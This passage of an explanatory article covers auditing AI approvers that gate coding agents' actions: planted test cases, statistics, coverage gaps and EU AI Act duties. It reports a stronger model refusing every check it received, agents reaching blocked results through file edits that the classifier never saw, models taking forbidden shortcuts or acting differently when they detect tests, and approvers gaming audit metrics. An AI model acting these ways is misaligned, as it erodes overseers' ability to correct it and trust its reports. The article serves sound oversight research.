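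The same directions helped predict which scores a cue would lower. On three sets of questions kept out of training, a simple predictor reached an AUROC of 0.82, compared with 0.63 for a language model that read only the text. This suggests activations can contain signs of bias that a reader would miss.

The steering tests, however, covered cues that made judges too harsh, while an auditor of approvals mainly looks for judges that are too lenient. Most favorable cues had little effect on scores. The clearest exception was a statement that someone had carefully revised the answer, which raised Llama 3.1 8B's scores by about 0.8 points on average. This cue resembles an agent's assurance that it has checked its own work, so it might be a good place to start looking for a leniency direction in an approver.

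Reading activations requires access to the model while it runs. Both studies used open-weight models. Only Anthropic could do the same for Claude Code, and only OpenAI for Codex. An operator could get this access by running its own approver on an open-weight model. Yang and colleagues reconstructed a checking procedure from Qwen Code's open-source checker, and the procedure can run with any model.

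### Does the written reasoning reflect the decision?

One objection to all text-based methods is that a model's written reasoning may not be what produced its verdict. Past the commitment boundary, for example, a model can keep writing doubts that have almost no effect on its answer. With closed models, the text may also be incomplete. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* describes a model whose provider charged for substantial hidden reasoning but never returned it, so users could not know whether the reasons they saw had led to the decision.

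Ahtisham and colleagues avoid this problem because they don't assume that the explanations are faithful. They ask only whether the wording predicts errors, which it can do even if the explanations don't describe the model's actual reasoning. But such a prediction holds only for the model, prompt and task on which it was tested.

The objection also matters less when the reasoning contains a warning. If an approver writes that a command will delete the only copy of a database and then allows it, the warning is on record whether or not it influenced the verdict. The auditor can ask why the approver did not block the command or send it to a person. Reasoning without a warning is weaker evidence that an approval was sound, because the approver may have missed the danger, never learned the relevant rule, or left its doubts out of the text.

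The auditor also needs a complete record of the reasoning. Yang and colleagues tried to explain the 17 wrong approvals that remained in one of their Codex runs after they had stated the rules, but 10 had no complete rationale on file, and they could not determine the cause.

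## How can an auditor test a suspicion and detect decline?

An auditor can reasonably suspect an approver of rubber-stamping if its reasoning is about the same length for every request, its confidence barely varies, or its text contains a contradiction. The log doesn't record which verdicts were right, so to test the suspicion, the auditor needs requests whose right answer is known independently of the approver.

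Unsafe requests accumulate slowly in ordinary traffic. If 1 request in 1,000 is unsafe, an auditor would have to go through about 60,000 requests to find 60 unsafe ones. It is usually faster to plant test cases, re-review a sample of real approvals, compare paired requests or ask a second approver.

### Planted cases

Airports routinely plant test cases using threat image projection, software that adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a real passenger's bag. After the screener raises the alarm or lets the bag through, the system reveals that the threat was artificial. Supervisors can then calculate each screener's catch rate without anyone carrying a weapon through the checkpoint. The fake threats have to appear unpredictably, and the library needs new images from time to time because screeners can learn to recognize the old ones.

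An operator can plant dangerous commands among an approver's requests in the same way, as long as the commands never run, even if the approver allows them. Yang and colleagues met this condition by resubmitting recorded requests to each product's checker without executing the actions.

Testing a whole product is harder, because the agent has to propose the dangerous action itself. *Ajar* (2026), which compares defenses for AI agents, got Claude Code's agent to propose chosen actions by putting an instruction in the system prompt, which a model receives before the user's request. When the researchers put the same instruction in the user's message, auto mode allowed every action. That may have been reasonable, since the user had apparently asked for the actions, but an auditor who planted cases this way would have measured a catch rate of zero. The agent also failed to propose some of the actions,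 so they were excluded from auto mode's results. If an agent avoids proposing the most dangerous actions, the cases that reach the approver may be unusually mild.

Planting too many dangerous commands can also end the test by switching off the approver. Claude Code, for example, returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, according to Anthropic.

An auditor should plant safe look-alikes as well. Yang and colleagues ran three coding products on operations tasks with a reference answer that fixed which targets the agent could change. Each action therefore had a known label:

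| Product | Out-of-scope actions blocked | Authorized actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 46% (11 of 24) | 37% (19 of 52) |
| Codex | 7% (6 of 84) | 10% (12 of 116) |
| Qwen Code | 20% (7 of 35) | 31% (15 of 49) |

Claude Code's checker blocked nearly half of the out-of-scope actions, but it blocked authorized actions almost as often, so the first column alone doesn't show whether it can distinguish the two. None of the three differences was statistically significant.

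Most of these out-of-scope actions broke rules that nobody had given the checkers, so the results reflect missing instructions more than careless judgment. To test for rubber-stamping, an auditor needs cases that an attentive approver could get right with the information it receives. The share of safe actions that an approver blocks also depends on which ones the auditor chooses. Codex blocked 10% of the authorized actions in these tasks but only 0.7% in a set of banking and Slack tasks.

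### How many cases are enough?

If an approver's miss rate is m, the chance that it catches n independent planted cases in a row is:

chance of no misses = (1 − m)ⁿ

An approver with a 5% miss rate has a 0.95⁵⁹, or about 4.8%, chance of getting through 59 cases without a miss, and the chance is smaller if its miss rate is higher. If an approver misses none of the 59, the auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence that its miss rate is below 5%. If it misses one case, the auditor needs 93 cases to support the same conclusion, and if it misses two, 124. Showing that the miss rate is below 1% at the same confidence level takes 299 cases with no misses.

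This standard is demanding, since an approver that misses only 2% of unsafe requests has about a 30% chance of catching all 59. The auditor should fix the number of cases and permitted misses in advance, because adding cases until the result looks good would invalidate the calculation.

A complete rubber stamp is much easier to detect. An approver that normally catches 80% of unsafe requests would miss five in a row only about 3 times in 10,000, so five planted unsafe requests could be enough to indicate a problem.

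Detecting a decline takes more cases, because the catch rate is uncertain both before and after. For an 80% chance of detecting a fall from p₁ to p₂ at the usual 5% significance level, the number of cases needed in each period is roughly:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

| Fall in catch rate | Planted cases needed per period |
|---|---|
| 90% to 70% | About 60 |
| 90% to 80% | About 200 |
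| 90% to 85% | About 680 |

Sixty variations on one force-push are not 60 independent cases, because an approver that misjudges one will probably misjudge the rest. Verdicts also vary from run to run, as they did in Yang and colleagues' repeated tests of Claude Code, so a small set of test cases can suggest a decline when the approver has not changed.

### Blind re-review of real approvals

Planted cases cover only the dangers that the auditor thought of. To find others, the auditor can have someone do a blind review of a random sample of real approvals, without seeing the original verdict, confidence score or reasoning, any of which could sway the reviewer. The sample should also include some denials so that the reviewer can't infer that every case was approved.

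The reviewer has to decide both whether the action was harmful and whether an attentive approver with the same information should have stopped it. If the user never mentioned that a folder belonged to a colleague, approving its deletion could be harmful but not careless.

Wrong approvals are so rare in ordinary traffic that a simple random sample may contain none. An auditor can review a larger share of the risky approvals and then scale up the results. Suppose an approver has allowed 2,000 risky requests and 98,000 routine ones, and the auditor re-reviews 300 of each. If 6 of the 300 risky approvals were wrong (2%), the auditor would estimate about 40 wrong approvals among all 2,000.

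If an auditor finds no mistakes in the 300 sampled routine approvals, they can be 95% confident only that fewer than 1% of all routine approvals are wrong, which could still mean up to 980 wrong approvals. Lowering that limit to 40 would require reviewing more than 7,000 approvals without finding a mistake, so an auditor should hesitate before calling routine approvals safe.

A model can do much of the reviewing if a person checks a sample of its work. In their study of auto mode, Ji and colleagues had Claude Opus label each action using reference answers. A person independently labeled 50 of the actions and agreed with Opus on 44. Reversing the six disputed labels would have changed the overall miss rate by less than 1.5 percentage points.

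### Paired requests

The most direct test for reflexive approval is to submit pairs of requests that are identical except for one dangerous detail. For example, after a user has asked for a local cleanup, one request might delete a branch on the user's machine and the other might delete the same branch on the shared server. A system that rubber-stamps will approve both, however long its reasoning is.

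Suppose an auditor tests 50 pairs. The approver allows both versions in 40 pairs, denies both in 2, and denies only the dangerous version in 8. If the detail made no difference to its verdicts, it would be equally likely to deny either version in each of those 8 pairs, and the chance of it denying the dangerous version in all 8 would be 1 in 256. The approver therefore responds to the detail, but it is still a poor approver because it denies only 10 of the 50 dangerous versions.

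The test also depends on which detail changes. Ji and colleagues wrote their prompts in two versions, one for a low-impact environment and one for a high-impact environment, such as a production job queue:

| | Low impact | High impact |
|---|---|---|
| All state-changing actions blocked | 11% | 29% |
| Unsafe actions missed | 88% | 75% |
| Safe actions blocked | 9% | 35% |

Auto mode was stricter in the high-impact environments, so it was not approving blindly. However, its false alarms rose more than its misses fell, so it was apparently no better at telling which targets the user had permitted. This comparison is looser than one with fixed actions, because the agent could act differently in the two versions and the figures include file edits that the classifier never saw.

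An auditor can also use pairs to test for deference by keeping the dangerous action the same and adding a false assurance to one version. The assurance should not turn a denial into an approval.

### A second approver

An auditor can send the same requests to a second approver that has not seen the first one's verdicts. When the two disagree, one of them is wrong, so those requests are worth reviewing by hand.

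Agreement is harder to interpret because both approvers may have missed the same danger. If their mistakes were independent, the auditor could estimate the number of unsafe requests with a formula that ecologists use to count animals:

estimated total = (caught by first × caught by second) / caught by both

Suppose a person confirms that the first approver caught 40 unsafe requests and the second caught 45, with 36 in common. The estimated total is 50. Together the two approvers caught 49, so about one got past both.

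In practice mistakes overlap, so the formula's estimate is too low. For Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, it predicts that 35 dangerous commands would get past both the testers and auto mode, but 110 did. Commands that look harmless to one reviewer are apparently more likely to look harmless to another, so an auditor should choose a second approver from a different model family or give it information that the first one lacked.

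### Judging approvals by what happened next

An operator can look for harm afterwards instead of judging whether each approval was right, as Anthropic did in its study of flagged Claude Code sessions. The sessions came from accounts that had opted in to data use, and a model graded each one on two scales from 0 to 10.

The first scale measured how severe the harm was. Overwriting a scratch file scored 0, deleting rows from a production database scored 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scored 10. The second measured how explicitly the user had asked for the action, to separate harm the user requested from harm the agent caused on its own initiative. Anthropic's figures of 6.3% for manually approved sessions and 2.4% for auto mode sessions count unrequested harm of severity 7 or more. The figure for manually approved sessions was higher at every severity level Anthropic tested.

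These percentages depend on which sessions the safety systems flagged. Suppose users ran 100,000 sessions in each mode, and 20 in each contained serious unrequested harm. If the systems flagged all 20 in each mode, but flagged 317 manual sessions and 833 auto mode sessions in total, the rates would be 6.3% and 2.4% even though the two modes were equally safe. Anthropic's announcement doesn't give the number of flagged sessions or the total number of sessions in each mode, so readers can't rule out a bias in either direction.

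Both percentages also exclude harm that the safety systems did not flag. An operator could estimate this harm by also grading a random sample of unflagged sessions, without telling the grader which mode each came from. Even then, the result would describe whole sessions, so someone would have to trace each harm to an approval or to an action that no approver saw.

### Detecting decline with a CUSUM chart

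A small decline can be hard to see in weekly figures because ordinary variation hides it. A cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart, a tool from industrial quality control, adds up the excess misses from week to week:

S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + x(t) − k)

Here x(t) is the number of planted cases that the approver missed in week t, and k is an allowance for normal misses. The total S starts at 0 and never goes below it, so a run of good weeks cannot offset later misses and hide a decline.

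Suppose an operator plants 20 cases a week, and the approver normally misses 2 of them, or 10%. The operator wants to know if misses double to 4 a week, so k is 3, halfway between 2 and 4. The alarm goes off when S reaches 5.

| Week | Misses out of 20 | Misses minus 3 | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | −2 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | +1 | 1 |
| 6 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
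| 7 | 5 | +2 | 3 |
| 8 | 4 | +1 | 4 |
| 9 | 5 | +2 | 6 |

The alarm goes off in week 9. The approver caught 90% of the planted cases in the first four weeks and 79% in the next five. No single week would have been convincing evidence of decline, since even a steady approver would miss 5 or more cases in about one week out of 23.

With these settings, a steady approver would set off a false alarm about once every six years. If its miss rate doubled, the alarm would go off after about five weeks on average. A lower threshold would detect a decline sooner but cause more false alarms.

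Both figures are valid only if the operator knows the normal miss rate, which takes a long stable period to establish. An operator who keeps updating that rate from recent weeks may also treat a slow decline as normal and never get an alarm.

### Why a model's catch rate changes

The alarm does not identify the cause. For an AI approver, the main candidates are a new model version, an edited policy, longer context and a different mix of requests. An operator can separate them by keeping a fixed set of complete requests with known answers and changing one condition at a time:

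| Possible cause | Comparison |
|---|---|
| New model version | The same requests and policy with the old and new models |
| Edited policy | The same requests and model with the old and new policies |
| Longer context | The same planted case early and late in a session |
| Different mix of requests | Catch rates within each kind of request |

Operators should make these comparisons even when a new version seems better. Yang and colleagues re-sent each product's recorded requests to a stronger model from the same company. When Claude Opus 5.5 replaced Sonnet 5, Claude Code's misses fell from 10 of 24 to 1. But Opus 5.5 refused to answer all 197 second checks it received, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. False alarms on 224 authorized actions from other tasks rose from 23 to 134. Anyone tracking only the catch rate would have recorded an improvement, although the approver had largely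 stopped giving reasoned verdicts. In Codex and Qwen Code, the stronger models missed slightly more than the old ones.

Small changes in the written rules can have large effects. When Yang and colleagues added to each request one sentence stating what the user permitted, Claude Code blocked 2% of authorized actions, down from 42%, and caught more of the out-of-scope ones. If an administrator deleted such a sentence from a standing policy, both kinds of error would presumably rise.

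More information about the targets helped some models and hurt others. Without the explicit rules, adding tool outputs and details such as each target's owner lowered Claude Sonnet 5's miss rate from 80% to 56% but raised GPT-5.6 Luna's from 36% to 53%. These rates come from a common test procedure, not from the products. An operator therefore can't assume that an approver will catch more when given more context.

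To test the effect of session length, the auditor should plant one copy of a case before the software condenses the conversation and another afterwards, because condensing it can remove an instruction.

A change in the mix of requests can lower the real catch rate even if the approver judges every kind of request as well as before. Suppose the approver catches 95% of obvious dangers and 60% of ambiguous ones. If the ambiguous share of unsafe requests rises from 20% to 50%, the overall catch rate falls from 88% to 77.5%. The result on a fixed test set would not change, so the operator has to reweight that result to match current traffic.

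### When fewer actions reach the approver

Planted cases sent straight to the approver also reveal nothing about coverage. For unsafe actions:

share stopped = share that reaches the approver × catch rate

An approver that catches 90% of the unsafe actions it reviews can keep that rate while the system gets worse. If it goes from reviewing 95% of all unsafe actions to reviewing 70%, the share the system stops falls from about 86% to 63%, but the approver's CUSUM chart would stay flat because its catch rate has not changed.

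User rules are one reason coverage shrinks, and most of them are very broad. According to Anthropic, in June 2026 about 5% of active command-line users of Claude Code allowed any shell command, and another 43% had a rule for an interpreter such as Python, which can do almost as much. Together these two groups made up nearly all of the 49.5% who had written an allow rule. A quarter of interactive sessions started in the mode that bypasses permission checks.

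Auto mode suspends such rules, so a user who switches to it should regain much of the lost coverage, but the rules apply again when the user switches back. An auditor therefore needs to know each session's mode, which can differ from the organization's default. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a command-line setting overrides the settings file, and a session starts in manual mode if auto mode is unavailable.

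Exemptions built into the product can matter as much as users' rules. Ji and colleagues at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and ETH Zurich found one in auto mode using their benchmark, AmPermBench. The 93 actions that never reached the classifier, 36.8% of the total, were all file edits. All 51 unsafe edits among them went through, and counting them raised auto mode's miss rate from 70.3% to 81.0%.

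The agent made many of these edits because it could not find the command-line tool it expected. In tasks that asked it to delete old stored files, for example, it opened "objects.json", which listed the files, and removed entries directly. In tasks about canceling jobs, the classifier could block a command to cancel someone else's job, but the agent could get the same result by editing "jobs.json", and the classifier did not review those edits. The agent used whatever tool was available, and Ji and colleagues do not think it was trying to evade review.

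They built these environments for the test and put the files that controlled jobs and services inside the project folder. Many real projects have no such files, so 36.8% is not an estimate for ordinary use. The exemption still existed in version 2.1.288 of Claude Code, which Wu and colleagues tested for their October paper.

In Ji and colleagues' records, every edit was marked "allowed", but auto mode's debug log contained no classifier calls for these edits. An auditor who treated each "allowed" as a judgment would have credited the classifier with 93 decisions it never made. To measure coverage, the auditor has to compare the approver's decisions with a separate record of everything the agent changed.

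### Continuous monitoring of judges

An operator could run such checks continuously. Dussert (2026), in *Who judges the judges?*, argues that an audit describes an AI system only at the time of the audit, and proposes continuous monitoring with an open-source framework called GovLLM. In this framework, a model has to pass tests and a human check before it enters production, and it goes into quarantine if its behavior drifts. Several AI judges score its outputs against criteria such as data protection and security. When their scores differ by more than a set amount, a person decides.

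Dussert also notes that a model with a steadily falling score usually stays in service until the score drops below a fixed threshold. A CUSUM chart can detect the decline before then.

The judges were not accurate enough to serve as an alarm. Dussert tested four small models on 49 cases with known answers, and their agreement with those answers ranged from 51.5% to 69.1%. Changing the order of the questions lowered one judge's agreement by up to 25 percentage points, which is more than the 20-point fall, from 90% to 70%, that an auditor might be looking for. Larger models might do better, but any judge that monitors an approver needs to be tested on its own planted cases. Dussert left it to later work to test whether disagreement can be used as a warning.

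### What if the approver notices the test?

Planted cases would overstate an approver's catch rate if it recognized them as tests and judged them more carefully than real requests. Recent evidence on AI agents makes this a serious concern. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research organization, found that models sometimes behave differently when someone is monitoring them, according to a Chinese news summary, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). The institute also tests new models before release for properties that help monitors catch bad behavior. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of these properties are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

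A model that notices a test does not always change its behavior. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the forum user peralice (2026) added a line to a task saying that it was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. With the line, the share of runs in which Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut fell from 34% to 7%. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, it fell only from 57% to 53%. Peralice calls the results very tentative, and they cover a single artificial task.

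An auditor can give an approver identical dangerous requests with and without a line saying they are a test. If the approver catches many more with the line, its catch rate on planted cases may be inflated whenever it detects that they are tests. If the catch rate stays the same, detecting a test probably matters less. Planted cases should also be harder to detect if the auditor makes them by changing one detail in real requests.

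Test awareness also complicates comparisons between versions, because a new approver that catches more planted cases than the old one may be better at judging requests or only better at spotting tests. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) recounts that in Anthropic's automated audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, a judge model flagged 43% of transcripts as containing a substantive choice shaped by awareness of being tested, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. Cheema objects that Anthropic says little about how much this awareness changed the model's behavior, or in which direction.

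None of this evidence comes from permission approvers, which see less of their surroundings than an agent does and have a narrower task. The possibility that an approver notices the test also weakens good results more than bad ones, because an approver that allows obviously dangerous planted commands has failed whether or not it noticed. Blind re-review avoids the problem because it uses verdicts the approver gave on real requests before anyone chose those requests for the sample.

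## What would an audit of one set of logs look like, step by step?

Suppose a company runs four AI approvers for its coding agents and wants to know whether any of them is rubber-stamping requests. The approvers and their figures are invented. Each has decided 10,000 requests from similar traffic. Of these, 9,000 were routine and 1,000 were risky, meaning they would delete something, change a production system or send data outside.

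| Approver | Approval rate | Slope of reasoning length on complexity | AUROC of confidence | Approvals whose reasoning names a danger | Planted cases caught, out of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 99.3% | 0.4 | 0.80 | 1% | 54 |
| Reflexive | 99.9% | 0.0 | 0.52 | 0.1% | 9 |
| Conflicted | 99.2% | 0.5 | 0.78 | 6% | 33 |
| Over-suspicious | 93% | 0.4 | 0.70 | 1% | 58 |

The names reveal the answers, which the auditor doesn't have at the start. The auditor can use the log to calculate the approval rate, the slope and the share of approvals that name a danger. A slope of 0.4 means that complex requests get about 1.5 times as many reasoning tokens as simple ones. The other two columns require a later test on requests with known answers.

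### Is the log complete?

The auditor first compares the log with a separate record of what the agents changed. Suppose the company's servers and databases show 1,250 risky actions by the careful approver's agent, but 250 have no matching decision in the log because users had written rules allowing them. The approver reviewed only the remaining 1,000, a coverage of 80%. If unsafe actions were equally common in both groups, the system would stop about 72% of all unsafe actions (0.8 × 0.9), although the approver catches 90% of those it reviews.

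Next, the auditor removes entries that were not judgments, such as approvals by fixed rules and denials caused by a failed check, because they can change the diagnosis. If 630 of the over-suspicious approver's 700 denials had been timeouts, it would have judged and denied only 70 requests, the same number as the careful approver, and the company would need a more reliable server. In this example, all 700 were judgments. The auditor also checks that no model or policy changed partway through the logs.

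### Splitting the decisions by risk

| Approver | Routine requests denied, out of 9,000 | Risky requests denied, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 15 | 55 |
| Reflexive | 3 | 7 |
| Conflicted | 20 | 60 |
| Over-suspicious | 480 | 220 |

All four approvers deny risky requests more often than routine ones. Even the reflexive approver's denial rate is about 20 times as high for risky requests, so it must be responding to some difference between the two. But it still allows 993 of the 1,000 risky requests. The careful and conflicted approvers look almost identical.

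The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, looked at employers whose hiring managers used automated scores to choose candidates. It frequently saw evidence that managers were unlikely to review lower-scoring candidates and were in effect rubber-stamping those scores. The employers argued that a person was involved in every selection. Without the split, the average review time for all candidates could have supported that argument, because the managers did look at high-scoring candidates.

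### Where one signal would mislead

An auditor who used only the approval rate would correctly suspect the reflexive approver but could not tell the careful approver from the conflicted one. An auditor who treated frequent denials as evidence of attention would rank the over-suspicious approver as the most attentive.

Reasoning length would make the conflicted approver look best, because its reasoning length increases most with the complexity of the request, but it still allows too many complex requests. The reflexive approver would look best on the share of approvals that name a danger, since only about 10 of its 9,990 approvals do. A share that low could mean that it approves only harmless requests or that it never checks for danger.

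The auditor now writes down a suspicion about each approver before testing it. The reflexive approver has a flat slope and almost never mentions danger, so the auditor suspects that it isn't judging the requests. The conflicted one names a danger in about 595 approvals, six times as many as the careful one, so the auditor suspects that it overrules its own warnings. The over-suspicious one probably blocks many harmless requests. Nothing stands out in the careful approver's log, but the auditor tests it anyway, because an approver that cannot recognize a danger may leave an ordinary log.

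### Testing the suspicions

The auditor plants 60 unsafe requests and 60 safe look-alikes for each approver, and decides in advance that an approver fails if it misses more than 10 of the unsafe ones. An approver that catches 90% of unsafe requests on average would fail by chance about 3% of the time, and one that catches 70% would pass about 1% of the time.

The reflexive approver misses 51 and the conflicted approver misses 27, so both fail. The careful approver misses 6 and the over-suspicious one misses 2, a difference that could easily be chance. They differ more clearly on the 60 look-alikes, of which the careful approver denies 5 and the over-suspicious one denies 24. Their d' values are about 2.7 and 2.1, so the over-suspicious approver is stricter but apparently no better at recognizing danger.

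Confidence scores add little here. The conflicted approver's AUROC is nearly the same as the careful one's, so its scores would help an auditor find its mistakes but not estimate how many there are. The over-suspicious approver's AUROC of 0.70 is based on only two wrong approvals, so its true value could be anywhere from about 0.3 to 1.

The auditor then looks at how each failure happened. All nine planted cases that the reflexive approver caught contained the words "drop database". The auditor noticed this pattern only after seeing the results, so it has to be tested on new pairs of requests. In these, the approver denies a command that drops an empty test database but allows one that deletes the same company's production records table by table, which shows that it reacts to the phrase and approves everything else.

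For the conflicted approver, the auditor reads a random 200 of the 595 approvals that name a danger. The user had clearly asked for the action in 192 of them, and in the other 8 the approver had taken a vague request as consent. At that rate, about 24 of the 595 approvals would be bad, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 12 to 46. Blocking every approval that names a danger would stop about 24 harmless requests for each bad one.

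### How many suspicions would be false?

The auditor compared four approvers on five signals, which makes 20 comparisons. If each comparison has a 5% chance of flagging a sound approver, the auditor should expect one false flag on average even when all four approvers are sound.

The problem grows with the number of approvers. Suppose a larger company screens 50 approvers, 48 sound and 2 failing. The sound ones alone produce 240 comparisons and about 12 false flags. If the signals are independent, those flags fall on about 11 approvers. Even if the screen also flags both failing approvers, 11 of the 13 flagged approvers are sound. Splitting every signal by three levels of risk would triple the number of comparisons.

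The Bonferroni correction, a standard remedy, divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. With 250 comparisons, the auditor would flag a signal only if chance would produce one that strong at most once in 5,000 comparisons. This keeps the chance of any false flag at or below 5%, but the auditor would need about 2.6 times as many cases to detect the same fall in a catch rate.

It often takes less work to accept the false suspicions and send all 13 approvers to the planted test. If the test has a 3% chance of failing a sound approver, it would probably clear all 11 who were falsely suspected. This works only if the test uses new cases, since reusing the old ones could repeat the chance results that made sound approvers look suspicious.

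### Which remedy fits which failure?

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy regulator for the EU's own institutions, published its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* in 2026. The checklist's many remedies for human reviewers include rotating them between tasks so that they don't act out of habit, capping their workload per shift, and having more than one person independently check high-stakes decisions.

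The reflexive approver is a model, so rotation and rest would not help. Asking it for longer explanations could add text to the log without changing the verdicts. A different approver has to take over the risky requests while the company changes the model or its instructions. Someone also has to review the 993 risky requests the model allowed.

| Failure | If the approver is a model | If the approver is a person |
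|---|---|---|
| Reflexive approval | Show it what the command would do, or change the model or prompt | Fewer prompts, rotation, a workload cap |
| Hidden conflict | A separate check that quotes the user's words of consent | Authority to refuse without being punished |
| Too many denials | Supply the missing context, then relax the instructions | Clearer rules about what users may authorize |
| Decline after an update | Return to the old version and repeat the same test cases | New training on what the system now does |
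| Low coverage | Narrow the rules that let actions bypass review | The same |

People can have hidden conflicts too. *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation draft from the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens), describes a hypothetical interviewer who thinks an applicant lacks leadership qualities but starts to doubt this because an algorithm gave the applicant a 9. The interviewer may defer to the score because a number can be easier to defend than an impression. More training in spotting problems would not help, since the interviewer had already noticed the problem. The EDPS proposes a formal power to halt the system without risk of reprisal.

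Simply relaxing the over-suspicious approver would also be a mistake. If its d' stayed at 2.1 and it denied only 5 of the 60 look-alikes, as the careful approver did, its catch rate would fall to about 76%. The company should first read some of the 700 denials to find out what information the approver lacked. If the company does nothing, users may turn reviews off to escape the interruptions, which would reduce coverage.

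After any of these changes, the auditor repeats the test with new planted cases.

### What does the EU AI Act require?

The EU's AI Act has rules on both logs and human oversight, but only for "high-risk" systems. Article 12, in the European Commission's published text, requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help people identify risks, monitor the system in use and track it after its sale. The article lists specific fields only for remote biometric identification, such as recognizing faces at a distance: the time of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the match. It doesn't explicitly require other high-risk systems to log confidence, reasoning text or review time.

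Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Since the article refers to "natural persons", a company could not meet the requirement by handing all the oversight to another model. Article 26 requires organizations that use these systems to assign overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and generally to keep the logs they control for at least six months.

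Under the EU AI Act, a system can be high-risk if it is part of a product already covered by the EU safety rules listed in Annex I, or if it has one of the specific uses listed in Annex III. Those uses fall into eight areas, including employment, education, essential services, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. An approver for an ordinary coding agent would usually meet neither condition. But the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treat components that together serve a high-risk purpose as one system, including agents that act in linked steps. An approver inside an agent that screens job applicants would therefore count as part of the screening system. Adding a human approver does not by itself take a system out of the high-risk category.

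These duties do not apply yet. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* lists start dates of 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in Annex I products. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the earlier deadlines and took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. One reason for the postponement was that the technical standards companies can follow to show compliance were late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated in October 2026, reports that only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared by then.

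### Why compliance does not settle whether a review was real

Both articles mainly concern what a system makes possible. A company could give its reviewers good training, a clear screen and a stop button, and they could still approve everything unread. The Act requires providers to enable awareness of automation bias, as Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, but a reviewer can be aware of the bias and still have it.

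It is also unclear how strictly authorities will test oversight. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes methods ranging from simple checklists to costly experiments on whether the oversight works. A test with planted cases would expose a human approver with the same conflict of interest, who might pass a checklist.

Documents about staff have the same weakness. The privacy professionals' association IAPP warns that companies point to an organizational chart as proof of oversight. It asks instead for a named reviewer, the reviewer's powers, the events that trigger intervention, the escalation route and a record of what happens when the system misbehaves. These details are better evidence that someone could have stepped in, but they don't show whether the reviewer read a particular request.

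Commenting on Phiri's *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval* (2026), a post on a European Commission forum, Royce Priem argues that a logged override doesn't show that the action was still reversible. Suppose an approver allows a deletion at 10:00:00, the command finishes at 10:00:02, and a person overrides the approval at 10:00:05. The log contains a human override, but the files were already gone. To tell a real intervention from a late one, an auditor needs a record of when the action took effect and whether anyone managed to undo it. Priem adds that software has to capture this at the moment of the decision, because nobody can reconstruct it afterwards.

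The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) recommends that where people rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the organization should treat the system as if it were operating on its own. By that standard, a company whose human reviewers caught 9 of 60 planted cases should plan as though nobody were reviewing.

### When the approver learns what the auditor measures

Suppose a company flags every human approval that takes less than five seconds. A reviewer can avoid the flag by waiting six seconds before each click, but an auditor may still detect this in the log, because the times will cluster just above five seconds for short and long requests alike. Six seconds is also too short to read a 200-word request. A threshold that depends on the request's length is harder to evade, but a reviewer can still do it by waiting longer on long requests.

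Models can change in the same way without any intent to deceive. If the company told the reflexive approver to discuss complex requests at greater length, its slope might rise from 0.0 to 0.4 while it still caught 9 of the 60 planted cases.

Training the conflicted approver to stop naming dangers in its approvals could do more damage. The share of approvals that name a danger could fall from 6% to 1% because the approver denies more of the actions that the user never authorized, or because it still allows them but leaves out the warning. If it then caught 50 of 60 new planted cases, up from 33, the training would have worked. If it still caught about 33, the problem would remain and the company would have lost its best evidence of it.

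The best defense is to keep some measures, and all planted cases, from becoming targets. The people who tune an approver may work to improve its reasoning or reduce its false alarms, but they should never see the planted cases, which should also stay out of its training data and prompt. If the company adjusts an approver until it passes a particular set of planted cases, that set has become a target and the auditor needs a new set.

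This is in some tension with the EDPS's checklist, which recommends regular reports to management and performance indicators for oversight, such as error detection rate and override frequency. Managers do need to know the results, but nobody's pay has to depend on them. Override frequency would be an especially poor target, since a reviewer can raise it by reversing harmless decisions.

### The cost of timing staff

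A log of how long each reviewer spends on each request also records how that person works, minute by minute. The EDPS's checklist includes measuring reviewers' average reaction time, and a team-wide average reveals much less about individuals.

Under Article 26 of the AI Act, an employer must tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk AI system on them at work. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists AI tools for managing workers as high-risk, so a tool that scores reviewers on their attention could need logs and human overseers too. Employers can tell staff that some requests are planted without revealing which ones. The EDPS would allow such tests only where they don't harm the reviewers' performance or the people affected by the decisions.

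Pooling the results also reduces the intrusion. If 12 reviewers each receive 5 planted cases, the employer has 60 cases, enough for a usable estimate of the team's catch rate. It learns very little about any one reviewer, because someone who catches 90% of unsafe requests still has a 41% chance of missing at least one of the five. An employer that disciplined people for a single miss would punish many careful reviewers.
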